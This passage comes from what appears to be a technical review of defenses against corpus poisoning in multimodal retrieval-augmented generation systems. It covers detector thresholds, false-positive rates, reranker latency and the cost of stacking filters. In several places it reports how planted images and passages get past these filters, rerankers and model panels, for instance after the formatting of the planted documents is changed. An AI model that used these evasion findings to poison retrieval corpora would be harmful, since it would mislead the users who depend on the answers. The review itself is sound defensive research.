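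Resetting the threshold is harder without examples of the new poison. When the padding consisted of ordinary sentences, a threshold set using only the scores of clean texts still missed 75.0 percent of the poison, down from 98.3 percent. When Kumar and Sahaym also removed the target question from the poison, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is close to chance, so no threshold could have helped.

These tests used only 40 questions per collection, and a different type of classifier with the same inputs caught all of the padded poison. The tests show that a detector with a high AUROC can still have a useless threshold, but not how often this happens. Readers often can't check for this problem, because 12 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed don't report the false-positive rate (the share of clean items wrongly flagged) at the threshold in use.

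The test of the forgery detector TruFor in *Vis-Poison* has the same gap, because it lacks scores for genuine photographs. The edited photographs scored about 0.11 on average, well below TruFor's default threshold of 0.5, which shows only that the default setting fails. A lower threshold might catch most of the edits if genuine photographs score around 0.02, but no threshold would work if they score around 0.15.

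### One percent of a large corpus

A false-positive rate that looks low can produce an enormous number of alarms when poison is rare. The InfoSeek corpus in *Poisoned-MRAG* holds 481,782 image-text pairs. If b items are poisoned and n are clean, and a detector catches a share t of the poison and wrongly flags a share f of the clean items, then the share of flagged items that are really poisoned is

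t · b / (t · b + f · n)

The table assumes that an attacker has planted five pairs and that the detector catches all of them.

| False-positive rate | Clean pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,818 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 482 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 48 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 51% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who spends one minute on each flagged pair needs about 80 hours to find the five poisoned pairs. Automatically deleting every flagged pair requires no review and removes only about 1 percent of the corpus. If each question depends on one useful image and the errors are spread evenly, about one question in a hundred loses the image it needs. The same detector can therefore be acceptable for automatic deletion but impractical for manual review.

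Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find poisoned texts among 200 medical texts. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, was 0.49 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the poison is hard to spot. But much of the drop may come from the rarity of the poison, because reviewers who found 80 percent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the genuine ones would get almost exactly these scores in both cases.

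Filters that run after retrieval examine far fewer items, but they run for every question. RAGuard wrongly removed 4.3 percent of passages on Natural Questions when nothing was poisoned. It examines 15 passages per question, so if its errors are independent, it removes at least one genuine passage for about 48 percent of questions. In a corpus with images, the removed item may be the only one that shows the answer.

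### Errors that a defense introduces

A lower attack success rate doesn't reveal what else the defense changed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defense. Under poisoning, let P be the share of questions on which the defense removes the attacker's answer, and J the share on which that answer appears only with the defense on. The net benefit is

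N = P − J

The tests used adapted versions of existing text defenses, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies but introduced it into 20 others, so 60 replies contained it with or without the defense. Even with clean retrieval, TrustRAG raised the share of replies containing the attacker's answer by 12 percentage points.

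Those counts come from string matching, which treats a reply as a success for the attacker if it contains the attacker's answer anywhere. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed replies, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

The scoring method can therefore change which defense looks best. The table shows how many of 100 replies on Natural Questions counted as successes for the attacker, again with one planted passage. In the last column, GPT-4o mini judged whether the reply endorsed the attacker's answer.

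| Defense | Reply contains the answer | Reply endorses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword counting, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Prompt warning of unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

The warning prompt seems to have made the attack more successful, with endorsements on HotpotQA rising from 35 to 61 percent. This is the closest available evidence on how a warning might affect poisoned images, so operators have good reason to test such a prompt before using it.

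The judge isn't fully reliable either. When it gave a definite verdict, it agreed with human reviewers on 64 of 69 replies. But it gave no definite verdict on 147 of 200 TrustRAG replies to clean HotpotQA questions, so the test doesn't show how many correct answers the defense loses.

Results can also reverse when the number of planted items changes. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread among the retrieval scores. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, the detectors intercepted 59 of the 60 replies containing the attacker's answer, but with five they intercepted none of 96. A single planted passage probably stands out from the genuine ones, while five can fill the list of retrieved passages with similar scores. A single edited photograph wouldn't stand out either if its original is in the corpus.

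Image studies mostly report totals, which don't show changes in individual answers. The purification test in *Poisoned-MRAG* at least reports accuracy on clean data with and without the defense.

### Seven filters on chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues tested their attack, M3Att, against more filters than most image studies do. They give charts for several collections and exact figures for chest X-rays retrieved with CLIP. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one planted item was retrieved.

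| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 60.7 | 75.9 |
| Clusters of images | 30.9 | 57.9 | 72.9 |
| Clusters of texts | 33.3 | 61.8 | 75.9 |
| Image-text similarity | 29.9 | 50.8 | 57.9 |
| Perplexity | 30.7 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Outliers among retrieved items | 29.6 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| Unusually high retrieval scores | 25.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Low retrieval scores | 32.6 | 58.9 | 73.2 |

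Checking whether image and text match reduced retrieval of poisoned items in the top five results by 18 points, so the check is more useful here than the charts suggest. It made little difference to the top result, and how many genuine pairs it wrongly rejects is unknown.

They also didn't tune the attack to the filters, so these figures are an upper bound on protection. With the filters on, they measured only retrieval. They tested diagnoses and reports by GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models without the filters, so nobody knows how much the similarity check would have improved the answers.

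### What the image tests cover

The table shows the conditions under which researchers have tested each defense with images. "Competing evidence" means that the corpus also contained genuine items relevant to the question. A dash means that no published test seems to exist.

| Defense | Perturbed images | Semantic edits | Adaptive attacker | Competing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query paraphrasing | Yes | – | – | Yes |
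| Fact-checking of captions | – | Yes | – | – |
| Removal of exact copies | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Cluster and outlier filters | Yes | – | – | Yes, retrieval only |
| Hub filters | Yes | – | – | Yes, retrieval only |
| JPEG compression | Yes, on agents | – | Yes, on agents | – |
| Diffusion purification | Yes | – | On classifiers only | Yes |
| Forgery detection | – | Yes | – | – |
| Image-text similarity | Yes | – | False captions only | Yes, retrieval only |
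| Evidence selection by text and metadata | Yes | Yes | – | Fixed evidence, no corpus |
| Rerankers | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, PRA-RAG | – | – | – | – |
| Passing on more images | Yes | Yes | Perturbed pages only | Perturbed pages only |
| Judges | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Warning prompts | – | – | – | – |

A filled cell in the table can still represent a weak test. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, for example, five planted pairs competed for three places. The row for passing on more images looks complete only because it combines separate studies of perturbed pages and edited photographs.

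The most important missing test would put edited photographs into a corpus with several genuine pictures of the same subject. Voting depends on those genuine pictures, so without this test its performance on images can only be calculated. Researchers could vary the number of genuine pictures from none to five, ask the same questions with and without the poison and the defense, and let the attacker discard edits that the defense catches. They would also need to count how many genuine pictures the defense rejects.

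No test in the table uses an answering model newer than those in *Vis-Poison*, and the models in the M3Att study are older. Newer models could resist forgeries better or worse, so an operator would have to rerun the tests on the model in use.

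## What combined defenses cost

Every defense misses at least one kind of poisoned image, so an operator may want to run several together, but their drawbacks add up. The most familiar drawback is a loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone doesn't show where the loss comes from, so an operator should also measure the recall of the correct image, the share of questions for which an image that shows the answer reaches the answering model. Other drawbacks are refused answers, the delay per query, and the one-time work of processing the corpus.

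Refusals need a separate count because they can make a defense look better than it is. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal, so a system that refuses every question would stop every attack by this measure. The evaluation therefore measured accuracy both over all questions and over answered questions only. If a system refuses 80 of 100 questions and answers 16 of the other 20 correctly, its accuracy is 16 percent over all questions and 80 percent over answered questions.

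### Searching by photograph and text separately

Changing how the system searches requires no detector. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested searching by the photograph alone and by the text alone on 20 InfoSeek questions, and both lowered clean accuracy too much. On the same questions, it also tested running the two searches separately and merging the results. The merged search passed six pairs to the model, three from each list, while the others passed three. The table gives percentages.

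| Search | Correct answers without poison | Clean-label attack succeeds | Dirty-label attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and text together | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Photograph alone | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Text alone | 15 | 75 | 40 |
| Separate searches, merged | 60 | 65 | 85 |

Merging gave the best tradeoff of the three changes, but still a poor one. It lowered clean accuracy by 35 points and left the dirty-label attack as successful as it was against search by the photograph alone.

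The merged search averages the two lists of results without filtering anything out. Under the clean-label attack, planted pairs made up 55 percent of the results for the photograph, 57 percent of those for the text and 56 percent of the merged results. Under the dirty-label attack, the figures were 93, 30 and 62 percent. Any benefit from merging must therefore come from the genuine pairs that remain in the lists.

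Let f be the share of questions that the attacker has poisoned. Under the clean-label attack, the merged search can answer at most 35 percent of those questions correctly, because 65 percent get the attacker's answer. Even if the ordinary search got every poisoned question wrong, merging would raise overall accuracy only when

60 · (1 − f) + 35 · f > 95 · (1 − f)

which requires f to be above 50 percent. Against the dirty-label attack, the same calculation gives 70 percent.

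Each of the 20 questions is worth five percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the merged search's clean accuracy runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so its lead over searching by photograph alone is uncertain. The results on OVEN were similar. Searching by text alone reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 20 percent but produced almost no correct answers. By comparison, purification lowered clean accuracy on OVEN by 12 points.

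### Four filters in a row

Suppose the town archive runs four filters, and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine photographs. If the errors are independent, the share that survives all four is

0.95⁴ = 0.81

If only one photograph shows the post office door, the system can pass it to the model at most 81 percent of the time, even with a perfect retriever. Based on the average accuracies that Liang and colleagues measured with and without the genuine image, this limit would reduce clean accuracy from 83.6 percent to about 77 percent.

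*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* reports that five variants of the text filter RAGuard wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 40 percent of clean texts on Natural Questions. An assumed error rate of 5 percent is near the low end of that range.

The errors of real filters probably overlap. One filter may flag a grainy scan of an old print as perturbed, and another may flag it as forged. The table keeps each filter's error rate at 5 percent and changes only the overlap. In the third row, 10 percent of the archive consists of old scans. Each filter rejects 41 percent of those scans and 1 percent of the other photographs.

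| Overlap of the errors | Genuine photographs that survive |
|---|---|
| Each filter rejects different photographs | 80.0% |
| Independent errors | 81.5% |
| Old scans rejected more often | 87.7% |
| All filters reject the same photographs | 95.0% |

Overlapping errors therefore raise average recall but concentrate the losses in certain kinds of image. In the third row, 96 percent of the ordinary photographs survive but only 12 percent of the old scans do. An archive that checked only its overall recall could lose most of its old scans without noticing, so it should measure recall separately for each kind of image.

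Combined filters do less harm to a text corpus if several passages state the same fact. The next table assumes that the system retrieves every genuine item showing the answer and that each survives the four filters independently. The last column matters if the system takes a vote after one forgery has passed every filter, because it takes two genuine items to outvote the forgery.

| Genuine items showing the answer | At least one survives | At least two survive |
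|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.5% |

Filters can weaken a later vote. If the model reads the pictures correctly, an unfiltered vote among two genuine photographs and one forgery gives the right answer. When four filters run first and miss the forgery, the vote is right only two-thirds of the time.

Redundancy helps less when a filter removes whole groups of passages. When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages to clean data, GuardRAG, the clustering filter for text, removed 27.2 percent of the retrieved passages. Most of these were spare copies, and accuracy stayed at 90 percent. The paraphrases lowered accuracy to 72 percent because the filter removed whole groups of them. The survival table's figures are too optimistic for a filter like this, because it wrongly removes several genuine items at once.

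Retrieving more items can replace some of what a filter removes. With three planted passages per HotpotQA question, GuardRAG's clustering gave 60 percent accuracy when the system retrieved five passages. The full version, which retrieves ten, gave 86 percent. Without a filter, going from five passages to ten raised accuracy only from 22 to 26 percent. Combining the filter with wider retrieval worked because the extra passages contained usable evidence. In the town archive, retrieving more might not help, because the items ranked six to ten might contain only more beaches and mail vans.

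### Counting the delay

Suppose a system reranks N candidates one at a time, answers from each of k images separately, and has a judge check the result. It needs

N + k + 1

model calls per question. For 16 candidates and five images, that is 22 calls, where a plain system makes one. RobustRAG's keyword version needs another call to write the final answer.

The delay depends on how many of these calls can run at the same time. As an invented example, suppose a reranking call takes 0.2 seconds, an answer from one image takes 1 second, and the judge takes 0.5 seconds. Run one after another, the 22 calls take 8.7 seconds. Reranking, answering and judging have to happen in that order, but if the operator has enough processors to run all the calls within each stage at once, the user waits only 1.7 seconds. Either way, 2,000 questions a day take almost five hours of processor time.

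Measurements in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) show that counting calls is only a rough guide. Each reranker in the table scored the same 16 page screenshots per question on one H200 graphics processor, some one page at a time and others all 16 in a single call.

| Reranker | Calls | Input tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B | 16 | 29,600 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B | 16 | 29,600 | 3.67 |
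| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | 28,800 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 4,400 | 1.27 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1 | 4,400 | 0.47 |

A single call to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took longer than 16 calls to either smaller Qwen model. The Gemma models were much faster, but they used about 275 tokens per page, compared with 1,850 for the Qwen rerankers, so they presumably received coarser versions of the pages, which could make small print harder to read. Putting all the pages in one call also lets a planted page influence the other pages' scores, which separate calls prevent.

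Answering from each item separately takes less time than the number of calls suggests. Xiang and colleagues timed RobustRAG with ten passages and Mistral 7B on one A100 processor. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times, because each call processes only one passage. The slowest case, keyword counting on short news questions, went from 0.46 to 1.68 seconds, and each of its prompts repeated the same four worked examples. With images, the picture would usually make up most of the input, so repeating the instructions should matter less, but nobody seems to have timed this.

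A system may be slow even before defenses are added. On long documents with text and images, *BayesRAG* (2026) reports 26 seconds per question for searching images, 52 for searching page screenshots and 29 for writing the answer. Ranking results by how well different kinds of evidence support one another took 10.21 seconds, compared with 9.36 for ordinary text reranking. The study did not test poisoning, and its searches are far slower than most users would tolerate. Operators should therefore measure the added delay on their own system instead of summing figures from different papers.

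### What combined text defenses achieved

No published study seems to have run several poisoning defenses together in a multimodal system and reported both accuracy and delay. Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on medical images, but ran them one at a time. The measurements of combined defenses come from text, where wrongly rejecting a passage is less harmful because other passages contain the same information.

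*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a filter at upload, a reranker that factors in trust, and a panel of three language models from different vendors. Against the original *PoisonedRAG* passages on Natural Questions, the three layers cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 percent. When the researchers changed only the formatting of the planted documents, all 500 they tested passed the upload filter, and the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with the defense and 56 percent without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85 percent with the defense and 86 percent without it.

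If three independent layers each missed 20 percent of the poison, only 0.8 percent would get through. But the layers here failed together because the reranker and the panel both depended on the same retrieved passages. All three models in the panel received the same planted text, so they agreed on the false answer. Agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 in a test where the attack succeeded almost every time. Mohanty and colleagues point out that having models answer from each passage separately would make the votes more independent than choosing models from different vendors does. The panel also needs up to two calls per model, or up to six in all.

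An edited photograph would expose the same weakness, because a reranker, a judge and every model in a panel would receive the same convincing picture.

Other combinations added little delay but gave limited protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a planted passage reached the top ten 84.6 percent of the time without a reranker and 73.2 percent with one, which added 100 to 200 milliseconds. Adding hybrid retrieval lowered the rate to 67.3 percent, but the attack still succeeded 41.5 percent of the time.

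The three-part defense in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) took roughly 5 to 35 milliseconds of a total of 1,912, nearly all of which went into generating the answer. A short delay alone doesn't justify keeping a part that doesn't help. Only one of the three parts changed the results under poisoning, and versions that included it scored slightly lower than no defense at both poisoning rates in the test. One of the other parts targets hidden instructions, which this poison didn't contain.

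Defenses can complement each other when they do different jobs. *RAGuard* (2026), unrelated to the earlier filter of the same name, combines a retriever trained on poisoned data with a check on how the answer changes when the system leaves out a passage. The check alone reduced measured attack success to zero, while the trained retriever alone left it at 7.2 percent. Together they kept it at zero and ranked genuine passages better than the check alone. With images, such a check could easily misfire, because leaving out the only photograph of the door would change the answer whether the photograph was genuine or forged.

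To find out which layers are worth keeping, an operator has to test combinations as well as single layers. In one test of all eight combinations of three layers, the layers interacted so strongly that none had a fixed effect of its own. Testing four filters this way takes 16 combinations, which is feasible on a few hundred test questions.

### Screening before anyone asks

Checks that don't depend on the question, such as duplicate removal, hub scans and forgery detection, can run once at upload, so they don't delay answers. For a corpus of n images, a check at upload takes n runs. If the system instead checks the k images retrieved for each of Q questions a day, it reaches n runs after n / (k · Q) days. The town archive gets 2,000 questions a day and retrieves five images for each, so it would reach n runs in half a day for its own photographs and in 48 days for a corpus the size of InfoSeek.

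An operator with a very large corpus could check each image the first time it is retrieved and store the result, so images that are never retrieved would need no checking. This suits slow methods such as purification, though the purified image would also need a new embedding.

The evidence for screening at upload is mixed. The upload filter in *TriShieldRAG* failed completely once the attacker changed the formatting, and a planted item that passes such a filter remains available for every later question.

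He's source filter, which relies on a list of approved sources, did better. It caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy in the main configuration, although a variant that handled the graph of facts differently lost 32 points. The main result may understate how much accuracy the filter sacrifices. Removing a genuine amendment to the building rules from the approved list also caused no measurable loss, but in 14 of 16 measurable cases the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph. A filter that fully blocked unapproved material would have stopped those leaks, and the system might then have lost the answers that depended on them.

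### Checking only some questions

Expensive checks can also run on selected questions. If the system picks out a share g of the poisoned questions for checking, and the attack succeeds at rate A without the checks and D with them, its overall success rate is

(1 − g) · A + g · D

If the attack succeeds on 65 percent of the poisoned questions the system misses (A) and 10 percent of those it picks out (D), its overall success rate is 48.5 percent when the system picks out 30 percent of the poisoned questions and 15.5 percent when it picks out 90 percent.

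Doubt is the obvious trigger, and some text systems already use it to save computing. *RASER* (2026) estimates the probability that a question needs more searching and stops early if that probability is low. In one example, the estimate was 0.164, below the threshold of 0.20, so the system replied "I don't know" to a question that more searching would have answered.

Doubt is a worse trigger under poisoning because a successful attack often produces a confident answer. In He's tests, poisoning lowered accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. Disagreement among a panel of models would also have been a poor trigger in *TriShieldRAG*, where the models agreed most when the attack was most successful.

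The subject of the question is a safer basis for deciding when to run every check. An operator can list the high-stakes questions in advance and run all the checks on those. The origin of the evidence could be a second trigger, for example when an answer rests on a single photograph from an unknown account. Looking up the origin in stored records takes almost no time, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. Neither trigger seems to have been tested against poisoned images.

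### Using images only where they add something

A poisoned image can't mislead a model that never receives it. In *Modality Relevance is not Modality Utility*, Li and Gai (2026) used 2,441 MultimodalQA questions, with no attacker, to study how often a system needs images. Their system described each image in advance and gave the answering model the description instead of the image.

| Rule for using images | Questions using images | Correct answers |
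|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 35.1% |
| Always | 100% | 44.6% |
| When the reference evidence includes an image | 39% | 43.0% |
| Only when images turn a wrong answer into a right one | 12% | 46.9% |

The last two rules need information that a real system doesn't have. The last rule did better than always using images because the descriptions sometimes led the model away from a correct answer.

Li and Gai also built a practical rule for deciding when to add image descriptions. The system first drafts an answer from text and tables, and a second call checks whether visual evidence is missing. A trained router then uses that result and features of the question and draft to make the decision. On questions held back from training, the router reached 44.2 percent accuracy while using images for about 45 percent of them. On WebQA, where each question needs either an image or text but not both, it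 only matched the accuracy of always using images, though with fewer images.

Such a router would protect the questions that text can answer, for instance from a universal hub. The router would do much less against an edited photograph, since an attacker can choose a question that only a picture answers. The second call recognized 94 percent of the questions whose reference evidence included an image, so most of those questions would still expose the model to the forgery. Relying on text also gives an attacker more reason to plant false text.

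Although the system used fewer images, it took 4.49 seconds per question, compared with 1.40 when it always used the descriptions, because a 72-billion-parameter model both wrote the draft and made the second call. Li and Gai expect that using a smaller model for the second call would remove most of the difference, but they did not test one.
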